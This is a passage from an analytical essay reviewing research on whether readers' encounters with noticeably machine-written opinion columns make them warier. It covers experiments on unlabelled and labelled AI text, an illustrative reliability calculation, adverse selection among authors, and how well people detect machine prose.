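The programmer who blogs as aphyr describes something similar. A nurse searched Google about an item on a blood test, read the AI-generated summary aloud, rephrased it in answer to questions, and realised only after several minutes that it was nonsense. Her training did catch the mistake, but slowly. (One anecdote can't show how often this happens.)

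Maynard developed the hypothesis for chatbots and acknowledges that nobody has tested it directly. An opinion column differs from a chatbot's answer in ways that should help the reader. It has a named author, who often has a visible interest in the subject, as an investor writing about the bond market does, and it isn't a personal reply to the reader's question. The point about fluency probably applies to columns too, but the points about helpfulness and apparent disinterest apply much less.

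In other respects the column reader is worse off than the chatbot user. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that the strategies people use to judge familiar sources are not enough to decide whether to believe a chatbot. Chatbot users at least know they are dealing with one, while the reader of an unlabelled column applies the usual strategies to the byline and may assume the named author took care over the text when they did not.

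Maynard thinks people could learn to be suitably sceptical of AI if they repeatedly saw it fail and knew that it had, but he adds that many errors go undetected, which limits the learning. Readers seem especially unlikely to learn this way from opinion columns, because they can try a chatbot's recipe the same evening but may have to wait a year to find out whether a columnist was right about interest rates.

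He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others because they trust their ability to spot problems, and so look less carefully or look for the wrong problems. This too is untested. An example would be a reader who is proud of recognising chatbot phrasing and pays less attention to whether the argument is sound.

### Wariness can fall on true and false text alike

If a reader does notice and becomes warier of other writing, it matters a great deal which writing. Sperber and colleagues mention that vervet and rhesus monkeys stop responding to alarm calls from an individual that has raised a series of false alarms. The monkeys distrust only that individual, whereas Brennan became wary of internet comments as a class, including those by people who had done nothing wrong.

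Some evidence suggests that readers already doubt too much. *Don’t Panic (Yet)* summarises Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis, which pooled more than 194,000 participants across 40 countries. Participants were good on average at telling true news from false, but they tended to err by doubting true news. In Polskie Radio's *Polish study finds Gen Z faces crisis of trust* (2026), the researcher Artur Urbaniak similarly describes young people who can often spot falsehoods but also doubt true information. Neither finding shows that machine-written text caused the doubt.

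The best reply in defence of greater scepticism is that readers will use reputation to decide what to trust instead of doubting everything. How well this works depends on where the reputations come from. In a small group, people can compare notes about someone they all know. Sperber and colleagues argue that, on a larger scale, reputations often spread among people who cannot check them and who accept them because everyone else does. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' society, warns on its blog that people who can't tell which facts are reliable will "hunker down with their social tribe". Readers who did that would be more selective about what they trust, but no better at judging what is accurate.

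Readers also can't easily do without trusted sources. A syndicated column on ArcaMax says that doing one's own research can work in subjects people know well, but "falls apart for everything else". People buying a pushchair can't crash-test every model, so they rely on reviewers, which the column calls "delegated trust". The same is largely true of opinion writing about economics or medicine. Most readers can't check Hausmann's claim about the current account, and if they stop trusting him they are no closer to knowing whether he was right.

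Sperber and colleagues are more hopeful about institutions that check both people and claims, such as courts, professional certification and peer review. An opinion editor can play a similar role. Turning to reputation would then be an improvement where editors check carefully, and much less of one where they fail to catch machine-written columns.

### An example with 100 columns

A calculation with invented figures shows how much readers can infer from the machine-written columns they notice. Its share of machine-written columns is about ten times what Albergotti found.

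Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 opinion columns. People wrote 70 of them, and 90% of those are reliable. A model wrote the other 30, and 60% of those are reliable. Ten of the 30 are so obviously machine-written that every reader sets them aside.

That leaves 90 columns. Of the 70 written by people, 63 are reliable, and of the 20 hidden machine-written ones, 12 are. So 75 of the 90 are reliable, or 83%. A well-informed reader who can't tell the remaining columns apart should trust each of them at 83%, even though the 70 human ones are 90% reliable. A reader who thinks the obvious cases were the only machine-written ones will still trust the rest at 90%, which is about 7 points too high.

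The result changes with the number of obvious cases:

| Obvious machine-written columns (of 30) | Columns left | Reliable columns left | Reliability of the rest | Overconfidence of a reader who thinks the rest are all human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 81 | 81% | 9 points |
| 10 | 90 | 75 | 83% | 7 points |
| 20 | 80 | 69 | 86% | 4 points |
| 30 | 70 | 63 | 90% | 0 points |

Trust in the remaining columns should rise as more machine-written ones become obvious, because fewer stay hidden. The number of columns already thrown out doesn't otherwise matter. If 70 human columns and 20 hidden machine-written ones remain, the right level of trust is 78%, whether the reader has thrown out no obvious columns or fifty.

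In general, trust should fall below 90% by the hidden share multiplied by the gap in reliability between human-written and machine-written columns. Here that is 20/90 times 30 points, or 6.7 points. If machine-written columns were as reliable as human ones, the gap would be zero and readers would have no reason to be warier.

Readers notice only the obvious machine-written columns, so they have to estimate the number of hidden ones from the share they think they catch. If they spot ten in 100 columns and catch one in three, another 20 are hidden. If they catch half, only 10 are hidden, and the remaining columns deserve 87% trust. If they catch one in five, 40 are hidden, and the figure is 77%. The same ten sightings can therefore justify quite different levels of trust, and readers rarely learn what share they catch.

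Noticing the obvious cases also does little for discernment. Treat trust as a rating out of 100, and suppose the informed reader rates the ten obvious columns at 60 and the rest at 83. The average rating is then 81.6 for reliable columns and 78.4 for unreliable ones, a gap of about 3 points. If all 30 machine-written columns carried a label, the reader could apply 90 and 60 separately, and the gap would be about 12 points. (The overconfident reader gets about 4, slightly more than the informed one, because discernment doesn't penalise a reader for trusting nearly everything too much.)

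Full labelling works this well only if readers know how reliable each kind of column is and no author evades the label. If ten of the machine-written columns were labelled and the other twenty were undetectable, readers would be in the same position as they were with ten obvious cases.

The example assumes that obvious machine-written columns are as reliable as hidden ones. A defender of the gain in scepticism could fairly object that an author who leaves chatbot phrases in the text has probably not checked the facts either. Suppose only 40% of the ten obvious columns are reliable. To keep the overall rate for machine-written columns at 60%, 70% of the hidden ones must be reliable, which makes the rate for all 90 remaining columns 86%. Readers would have a better reason to reject the obvious columns, but they would also underrate the hidden ones by judging them from the obvious ones.

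### Careful writers lose the reward for care

A reader who puts 83% trust in every remaining column trusts each human-written one about 7 points too little and each undisclosed machine-written one about 23 points too much. An author who spent a week checking facts gets the same credit as one who spent ten minutes with a chatbot, so some careful authors may decide that the checking isn't worth the time.

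Economists call this problem adverse selection. Buyers who can't judge quality will pay only for average quality, so sellers of the best goods leave the market and the average falls further. Suppose 20 of the 70 human authors in the example switch to a model, and readers still spot only ten machine-written columns. The reliability of the remaining columns drops from 83% to 77%, and the 50 authors who still write for themselves have even less reason to continue.

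The economist Joshua Gans makes a related argument about "AI slop", meaning content that people produce with AI and minimal effort. AI makes both good and bad content easier to produce, but he argues that it favours the bad, because the effort once required had mostly kept bad content out. He expects both kinds to fill people's attention, as spam once filled email, until people no longer trust anything to be informative and even an honest writer can't inform them.

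Simon and Altay accept part of this. They assume that cheaper production will help people who spread misinformation more than it helps news organisations, which have reputations to protect. But they don't expect a collapse, because most readers stay with a few sources they know. They disagree with Gans mainly about whether readers can keep cheaply produced text out of the places where they read.

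Adverse selection should also be weaker among authors who publish regularly under their own names. Sperber and colleagues point out that honesty can be a disadvantage in the short run and still benefit people in the long run, if they keep dealing with each other and remember past dealings. Staff columnists are in that position with their readers. A guest who writes for a newspaper once a year has less to gain from a reputation among its readers, and much of the suspected machine writing has appeared in guest columns.

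Gans's remedies overlap with what the optimists expect readers to do anyway. He wants an intermediary to sort good content from bad for readers. Software does this fairly well for email and less well for phone calls, but he fears that AI will become good enough to defeat it. Trusted outlets could do the sorting instead, but AI can imitate them too. He therefore proposes that outlets prove where their material came from. The publisher would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and record it in a signed public database where readers could check their copy.

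A hash check would protect readers against a forged *Financial Times* column, but Hausmann's would have passed because the *Financial Times* did publish it. A hash can confirm which newspaper published a text, but readers still need the author or the newspaper to tell them whether a model worded it.

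## Experiments on text that carries no label

A machine-written column can make readers wary only if they wonder who wrote it. Several researchers have tested whether people wonder about this when nobody raises the subject, and have found that they mostly don't.

### Readers who hear nothing about authorship

Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar of the University of Michigan ran the most direct test, reported in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025). They later extended the paper with a second experiment and published it in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Molnar has also summarised the original paper for general readers in an article that the university excerpts on its website.

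For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 647 American adults in late 2024 and asked each to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a cover letter for a data analyst's job, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all four, and the researchers edited them only lightly. Neither the recruitment notice nor the instructions mentioned AI.

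After reading the email, one group went straight to the questions. Zhu and Molnar told a second group that Alex had written every word, a third that Alex had generated the whole message with a chatbot and changed nothing, and a fourth that it could be either. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings on a scale where zero is the average for that email and one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings differed.

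| What the group knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote the email | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote the email | −0.94 |

The difference between the first two groups is well within chance. People who read a chatbot's prose without being told about the chatbot rated Alex about as highly as people whom the researchers had falsely assured that Alex wrote it. The group that knew about the chatbot rated Alex 1.33 units lower than the group that believed Alex wrote the email, so chatbot use did matter to people when they knew about it.

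A few uninformed readers could still have suspected a chatbot without noticeably changing this average. Within the confidence interval, the uninformed group's true average is at most 0.08 below that of the "Alex wrote it" group. If suspecting a chatbot hurts the sender as much as knowing that one was used, then at most about 6% of uninformed readers suspected it. The limit would be higher if suspicion hurts the sender less than knowledge does.

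Zhu and Molnar make a similar calculation for the fourth group. They treat its rating as a weighted average of the ratings from the two groups that had a definite answer, and solve for the weight:

0.13 = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

This gives a p of about 19%, which is the chance of chatbot authorship implied by participants' ratings of Alex even after they were told that a chatbot might be involved. Zhu and Molnar consider this too generous, because 46% of the same participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But someone who used a chatbot for one message in that time may have written all the others unaided, so 19% could be a reasonable guess about any single email. The uninformed group's rating is harder to defend. Hearing that a chatbot might be involved lowered the average by 0.30, so the possibility mattered to people once they thought of it.

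Zhu and Molnar offer several explanations. People may not know what chatbots can do, though participants who rated themselves as more familiar with the tools gave much the same ratings. They may think a false accusation is worse than being naive. They may also prefer to think well of others, and participants guessed that 34% of their close contacts had ever used a chatbot for messages, compared with 42% of Americans. Or they may never have received a convincing message that later turned out to be machine-written. This last explanation offers the most hope that readers will learn from bad machine prose, because more such experiences could then make them warier.

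The second experiment took place seven months later, with 654 new participants and new messages: a social media post about an internship, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports the same result. This time Zhu and Molnar also asked how much mental effort the sender had made. Uninformed participants assumed as much effort as those who believed a person had written the message, so they still treated fluent prose as evidence of work.

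In the full version of his summary, Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Molnar reports that people who used AI at least every other day were no more sceptical by default than people who never used it. They did penalise the sender slightly less when they knew AI had written the message.

Participants imagined a message from a friend or an applicant, with nothing at stake, and readers may approach a newspaper column differently. Molnar himself thinks suspicion is already high in some settings, such as universities. The comments under Hausmann's column suggest that it was also becoming high among readers of opinion pages by August 2026, more than a year after Zhu and Molnar's second experiment.

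### What the wording does when nobody suspects it

LinkedIn posts resemble columns more than private emails do, because people publish them under their own names to a wide audience. Joos and colleagues took six real posts from before 2020 and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3, rewrite each one under four instructions. Each of the 214 participants saw one original post and three rewritten ones, with the authors' names removed and no mention of AI.

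Participants trusted the two kinds of post about equally. The rewritten posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.13), so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely.

Joos and colleagues then asked the same people whether a human alone had written each post. They were right 49% of the time, wrong 38% of the time, and undecided otherwise. Joos and colleagues describe this as near chance and conclude that readers assume a human author when in doubt. But the readers attributed 43% of the rewritten posts to AI and only 22% of the originals, so they could evidently tell the two apart to some extent. Their overall score was low because they leaned towards answering "human" and three quarters of the posts were rewritten. Still, even when asked directly, they failed to identify more than half of the rewritten posts.

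Some of the posts that readers most often identified as AI-written also scored higher for trust. Readers identified Claude's rewrites more often than Gemma's (49% against 37%), yet rated Claude's as more trustworthy. Posts to which the model had been told to add one new idea were the easiest to identify, and they scored higher for trust than posts it had merely refined, although nobody had checked the new idea. Asking the model not to sound like AI seems not to have helped, as readers identified 45% of those posts and only 39% of those it was simply asked to refine. These results are hard to reconcile with the argument that recognisable machine prose makes readers wary, though participants rated trust before anyone asked them to think about authorship.

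In a much larger project on political opinion, readers trusted the machine's wording more. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their views on propositions about subjects such as immigration and healthcare. A model then wrote its own version from the writer's numerical rating of the proposition, bullet points or finished paragraph, and the writer could edit the result until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed only 23% of these versions, usually slightly, and preferred them to their own paragraphs 63% of the time. "Machine-written" describes these versions better than the paper's term, "AI-assisted", because a model supplied most of the wording.

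More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without hearing anything about AI. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the model's versions 23 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer than the same writers' own paragraphs. The model's versions also made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, and readers were much more likely to think the writers were well educated.

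In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. They gave 802 new readers 20 pence per paragraph and let them send any part of it to the writer. The writer would receive three times the amount sent and could choose how much to return, so sending more meant trusting the writer more. Readers sent 1.56 pence more when they had read the model's version. In a separate test with 7,996 readers, the model's versions moved opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale. When the model had only slightly changed the impression the writer gave, the extra amount sent shrank to about half a penny and the extra persuasion disappeared.

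The model helped weak writers most. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unusually hesitant gained 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than 3. This may explain why Joos and colleagues found no average effect, since people who post on LinkedIn for work probably write clearly already, so a model has less to improve. The same should hold for professional columnists, but it may not for the outside experts whom Gigot allows to use AI at the *Wall Street Journal*.

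The results also complicate Gigot's test of whether the argument is the author's own. Writers in the study disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme, but they approved paragraphs that did, and warning them beforehand made no reliable difference. An author can therefore approve every sentence of a machine-written column and still sound more certain than they would have in their own words.

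The paragraphs were only 100 to 150 words long, and their authors were anonymous. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were current in mid-2025 and have since been replaced. Within those limits, unlabelled machine prose raised trust in its authors on average, the opposite of the third step in the chain.

### The Replicant Effect

Readers who do suspect that a machine wrote a text behave differently. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed this in 2019, before chatbots were common, using profiles of hosts on the home-rental site Airbnb. The hosts had written all the profiles themselves, but the researchers led some participants to believe that people had written every profile, some that AI had, and others that the profiles were a mixture.

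According to Joos and colleagues, suspecting that AI had written a profile lowered trust in the host when participants thought the profiles were a mix of AI-written and human-written text, but not when they thought AI had written all of them. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect, which recalls the androids that pass for people in *Blade Runner*. No profile was actually written by AI, so the hosts who lost trust had all written their own.

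Joos and colleagues think the mixture matters because it gives readers a reason to ask who wrote each text. It may also have a social effect, because when only some hosts use a tool, a host who seems to have used it may look lazier than the rest. If every host uses it, readers learn nothing about any one host from its use. (Zhu and Molnar's participants used words such as "lazy" for Alex once they knew about the chatbot.) Dibia points out that Amazon's bookshop is a mixed setting, and so are newspapers that accept both human and machine-written guest columns without labels.

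If the effect carries over to columns, suspicion should harm authors most while readers still believe that many columns are human-written. The suspicion could fade if people came to assume that nearly everything is AI-written, so any gain from readers' wariness may be temporary. Nobody has followed readers for long enough to find out.

Later studies mostly support the finding that believing a machine wrote a text lowers ratings, whether or not the belief is correct. In 2023, Hohenstein and colleagues studied "smart replies", the responses that messaging apps suggest. People thought less of conversation partners they suspected of using them, but actual use improved impressions, as PsyPost reports in *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy between the effects of perceived vs actual use of AI in conversations*. In Zhu and Molnar's "it could be either" group, uncertainty about whether AI wrote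 a single email also lowered ratings of Alex by 0.30 units. This was a little over a fifth of the drop when readers were certain that it did.

The closest of these studies to newspaper opinion is a master's thesis from the Kyiv School of Economics, *Perceived Persuasiveness of AI-Generated vs. Human-Written Texts Among Ukrainian Young Adults* (Tuzko, 2026). Tuzko had 123 young Ukrainians rate four unlabelled argumentative texts each. Whether a human or a machine had written a text made no difference to how persuasive or credible they found it. They gave lower ratings to texts they believed were AI-written, equally whether they were right or wrong. Excluding unsure answers, they identified the type of author correctly 52% of the time.

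The thesis doesn't establish whether the suspicion or the low opinion came first. Readers who find a text weak may be more likely to think a machine wrote it, as Jonathan Alpert suspected of his critics. Tuzko found the same pattern regardless of readers' prior views on the topic, so disagreement with the argument can't fully explain it. But readers who agree with an argument may still think it is badly made.

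Most of the signs that Tuzko's participants used were unreliable. The best one was a text's detachment from the realities of the war, which participants could recognise because they were living through the war themselves. This is a judgement about content, so it would also count against a human author who knew nothing of the war.

### Guessing the author and judging the claims

*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026) compared readers' guesses about authorship with how much they believed the content. Each of 99 students at a Polish university read one of three conversations about exercise and mental health, all generated by GPT-4. One was accurate. Another made plausible but unsupported claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain". The third was entirely made up, and included the claim that muscles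 have electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways.

On a seven-point credibility scale, students rated the accurate conversation 5.3 on average, the moderately false one 3.7 and the wildly false one 3.4. They clearly distinguished accurate information from false, but found plausible falsehoods only slightly more credible than absurd ones.

When Rządeczka and colleagues then asked who had created the conversation, 62% of the students recognised that AI was involved. Recognising this made no difference to their judgement of the content. The average credibility rating was 4.1 among students who recognised the AI, 4.2 among those who thought two humans were talking, and 4.1 among the unsure.

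Intellectual humility, meaning a readiness to admit that one's own views about health might be wrong, did correlate with better judgement. Humbler students rated the two false conversations lower, but not the accurate one. Rządeczka and colleagues call this pattern suggestive rather than conclusive because there were only 33 students per conversation.

These results seem to contradict Tuzko's on authorship, but differences in design might explain this. The Polish students read a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, where a machine's involvement wouldn't suggest that an author had been lazy or deceptive. Tuzko's readers judged arguments that they could have expected a person to make. Rządeczka and colleagues also asked about authorship only after the credibility ratings, so some students may not have considered it until then. With 99 participants and one conversation per condition,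 a small penalty could also easily have gone undetected.

In both studies, readers could find fault with a text without correctly identifying its author, and neither provides evidence that people who recognised machine writing were better at recognising falsehood.

### Who can recognise machine-written text

Most readers are poor at recognising machine prose even when looking for it. Jakesch and two colleagues (2023) ran six experiments with more than 4,600 participants, who couldn't reliably tell generated profiles from human ones on professional, hospitality and dating sites. A systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), lists similar failures among professionals. Eight spine surgeons and trainees couldn't tell which personal statements AI had written, and 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell a model's advice from an expert's. Sixty-three German university lecturers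 did slightly better, correctly identifying 57% of machine-written academic passages and 64% of human ones.

The news study by Loth and colleagues is weaker evidence than its 1,054 participants suggest. About 98% of the items were machine-written, so if participants saw them in proportion, only around 46 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human writing. Loth and colleagues also state that everyone rated at least five items, which would have produced more than 5,000 judgements, not 2,318. Their observation about tiredness needs the same caution. They report that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly called everything fake. If that is right, long practice at looking for fakes can leave readers more sceptical and less accurate.

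People who often use ChatGPT for writing do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to read articles in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American publications, and a model had written the other half to the same headlines. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than guessing. They labelled 57% of the machine-written articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. Their confidence nevertheless averaged 4 out of 5.

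Five readers who often wrote or edited with language models flagged 93% of the machine-written articles in the same batch and only 3 or 4% of the human-written ones. They then read four more batches, including articles by newer models and articles that the researchers had disguised by paraphrasing them or by telling the model to sound human. The majority view of the five was wrong on one article out of 300.

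The two groups looked for different things. The less experienced readers were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone, and thought people make fewer grammatical mistakes than models do. The experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and recognised formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says" where models tend to write "notes" or "explains".

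People usually read a newspaper alone, so the individual scores matter more than the vote. Across all five batches, the experienced readers individually caught an average of 87% of the machine-written articles and mistook 5.6% of the human-written ones for machine-written. One of the five caught only a sixth of the undisguised articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of the disguised ones. Another, who had never used Claude, misjudged 30% of the human-written articles in the batch that included Claude's. The skill seems to depend partly on knowing how a particular model writes, and readers may need to update it as models change.

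Semafor's count suggested that 3% of guest columns are machine-written. At that rate, the average experienced reader of 1,000 columns would catch 26 of the 30 machine-written ones and wrongly suspect 54 of the 970 human ones. About two-thirds of those suspicions would be wrong, so even readers who are good at spotting machine prose could distrust more honest columnists than dishonest ones. An inexperienced reader's suspicions would be right about 3% of the time, which is no better than picking columns at random. Ordinary readers may do better than this in practice, because they probably suspect a column only when the signs are strong.

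Five readers are also too few to show how common the skill is. Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because they resembled the first, who edited model-generated text every day and had scored almost perfectly. Knowing about the technology may not be enough, since *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) cites studies in which even people who knew about language models couldn't recognise text the models had written. Editing a model's prose every day would give a different kind of knowledge, a familiarity with how the model writes.

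The models in Russell's test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, have all been replaced. Joos and colleagues used a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they tested general readers on posts that a person had drafted. Software has produced the best recent detection results. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), a test from November, scored models on whether they could tell both who had worded a text and who had supplied its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right for 27% of documents, and today's leading models do so for 91%. Anyone with a chatbot can now get a fairly good second opinion on who wrote a column, but only if they are suspicious enough to check.

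### Which readers obvious text could make warier

People who write with language models regularly are the likeliest to notice a badly disguised column. They are also the people with least to learn from it, because they already know how little work a fluent paragraph takes. And being able to recognise machine prose doesn't mean looking for it, since Zhu and Molnar's frequent users were as unsuspecting as everyone else when nobody mentioned AI. (Those participants used chatbots for all sorts of purposes, so few of them may have had the skill of Russell's experts.)

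Readers who rarely use the tools have more to learn, but they notice less and are often wrong when they suspect something. They may well become warier of writing in general. This would probably lower their trust in human authors with a neutral style or unusual vocabulary, because Russell's inexperienced readers took those as signs of AI text.

Some readers fall between these groups, using style as a guide without being experts. After Joos and colleagues' experiment, 64% of participants said that whether a post sounded like AI had affected their ratings. Those participants rated the rewritten posts slightly lower than the originals. The link was weak, and people don't always explain their own judgements accurately, but these readers are perhaps the most likely to benefit in the way that defenders of unlabelled text have in mind.

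How readers would react to obviously machine-written text is unknown. Molnar writes that people usually don't suspect AI "unless it is obvious", but his messages were polished, and none contained the kind of slip that readers point out in comment threads. The other experiments used similarly clean text, and most took a single short sitting (about 12 minutes for the LinkedIn study). None measured whether spotting one machine-written text changed how readers treated the next.

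Molnar told Dolan that he is now testing whether people become more sceptical after bad experiences that affect them personally. Something similar would have to happen for readers to become more sceptical of columns. Even if he finds such an effect, it may be weaker for opinion writing, because discovering that a chatbot wrote a friend's apology probably hurts more than discovering that one wrote an economist's column on tariffs.

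## Experiments that label text as machine-written

Few of Zhu and Molnar's participants thought of a chatbot until the researchers mentioned one. Experiments with labels tell readers that the text is machine-written, so they can directly test distrust, the third step of the chain.

### Credibility and persuasion

Researchers have looked for distrust in two ways. Some measure credibility by asking participants how accurate or trustworthy a text seems. Others measure persuasion, which is how much the text changes participants' opinions on its subject.

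Credibility and persuasion can diverge because people can sometimes accept an argument without trusting whoever made it. A reader of Hausmann's column could follow the reasoning from saving and investment to the current account deficit and be convinced, whether an economist or a chatbot had worded it. But most readers have to take a bare statistic on trust.

Participants also draw on different things to answer the two questions. The label is an obvious clue when they judge how accurate a text is, but they can also use their values and what they already know when asked whether colleges should pay their athletes. A label may therefore lower their accuracy rating without changing their opinion.

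### Whether labels weaken persuasion

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured opinions directly because earlier research had found that ratings of political content don't reliably reflect how persuasive it is. They recruited Americans through the survey platform Prolific in July 2024 and analysed the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each participant rated their support for a policy proposal from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rated their support again.

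Gallegos and colleagues used four proposals, on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), importing drugs, paying college athletes, and the legal liability of social media platforms. They chose little-discussed subjects on which few people have firm views, because a label can only weaken a message that would persuade people without it. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one message for each proposal, and the researchers corrected its factual errors.

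Everyone assigned to a proposal read the same message. One group was told that an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and the third was not told who wrote it.

The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference:

| Comparison | Difference in support after reading (points) | 95% confidence interval |
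|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label against no label, excluding people who disbelieved their label | −0.09 | −1.96 to 1.78 |
| AI label against human label, excluding people who disbelieved their label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

Disbelief can't explain the result. In the AI group 94.6% of participants believed the label, as did 89.3% in the human group, which makes 92.0% for the two together. (The abstract of Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint gave 94.6% as the combined figure, but the published version corrected this.)

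The null result doesn't rule out a small effect. Its confidence interval suggests that the AI label could plausibly have reduced the message's effect by up to 1.73 points, or about 18%, compared with no label. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a label that cuts persuasion by a quarter, but they are compatible with a cut of a tenth. Gallegos and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels, so they would probably have missed a difference of one point. In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, the model's wording added only 1.4 points of persuasion, so a label could cancel that whole advantage without Gallegos and colleagues detecting it.

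When asked afterwards, 31% of the unlabelled group thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The label raised belief in AI authorship by about 64 percentage points rather than 100. If that belief is what reduces persuasion, the largest loss compatible with the interval is about 2.7 points (1.73 divided by 0.64), still less than a third of the message's effect.

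The word "expert" is a more serious limitation. It may have made the AI seem competent enough to offset a penalty that a plain "AI-generated" label would have brought. The comparison with the human label is fairer because both labels claimed expertise, but Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that readers may give a person more credit for expertise than they give a machine. The messages also had no byline, whereas readers of Druckenmiller's column could rely on his reputation.

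The AI-labelled message moved older participants about 3 points less than the human-labelled one did (interval 0.46 to 5.80), but no other subgroup showed such an effect. If newspaper readers are older than average, labels on opinion columns may have a somewhat larger effect than the study found overall.

Some other researchers have found that people are less persuaded when they believe they are reading or talking to an AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. It also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The discussion reduced belief in the theories, and did so more when participants thought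 they were talking to a human. These results needn't conflict with the null result from Gallegos and colleagues, because a correction asks people to give up a belief, and that study deliberately used subjects on which people had few prior beliefs.

According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI and human communicators did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing intentions. Huang and Wang compared communicators rather than labelled and unlabelled copies of the same text, so their averages don't isolate the effect of a label.

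### Whether labels lower credibility

A British experiment found that AI labels reduced credibility but not support. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 adults in mid-2024. Their panel recruits people from randomly chosen postal addresses, so the participants represent the public better than the volunteers in most of these studies.

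Participants read an article about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The researchers wrote this sentence to comply with existing and proposed labelling laws.

The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about basic income. Support for the policy was 0.022 points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain.

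The apparent divergence is uncertain because Wang and colleagues asked about support only once, after everybody had read an article. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how far the article moved opinion, and if it moved nobody, the label had no persuasive effect to reduce. Gallegos and colleagues avoided that problem by asking twice, but their labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy either, so their experiment doesn't show divergence.

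Small effects are also harder to detect in opinions than in ratings. If persuasion fell in proportion to credibility, a 4% loss of credibility would reduce a 9.74-point shift in opinion by about 0.4 points, far too little for Gallegos and colleagues to have detected. Labels could in principle affect credibility and persuasion differently, but these two experiments don't rule out a slight reduction in both.

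Wang and colleagues also asked participants how concerned they were about misinformation in online news, and the label made no difference to their answers. If a machine-written article had a spillover effect, making readers warier of online text in general, they might express more concern. But this is a weak test because it relies on one question asked after one article.

Half of the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. Judging by the reported averages, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 in that half and 0.24 in the other. Generative AI was still unfamiliar to many people in mid-2024, and 53% of those asked had heard at most a small amount about it or weren't sure. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes partly from surprise. If so, it may have shrunk as people got used to the technology, unless reading bad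 machine-written text for two more years has given them better reasons for distrust.

The best-known results on credibility are older still. Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran the first experiment in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* in August and September 2023, with almost 2,000 Americans. Each participant saw 16 headlines, half of them true. Every story had an original headline and a version by ChatGPT 3.5, and the researchers varied which headlines carried the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence".

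Labelling the machine-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. Ratings fell by a similar amount when human-written headlines were mistakenly given the same label. However, readers didn't treat "AI-generated" as equivalent to "false". Across ratings of accuracy and willingness to share, labelling a false headline as false had an effect of 9.33 percentage points, compared with 2.66 for the AI label.

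Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals. The label therefore lowered a machine-written headline's rating by about as much as ChatGPT's wording had raised it, so a labelled machine-written headline would receive almost the same rating as an unlabelled human one. That is a modest result for anyone who hopes labels will make readers more sceptical.

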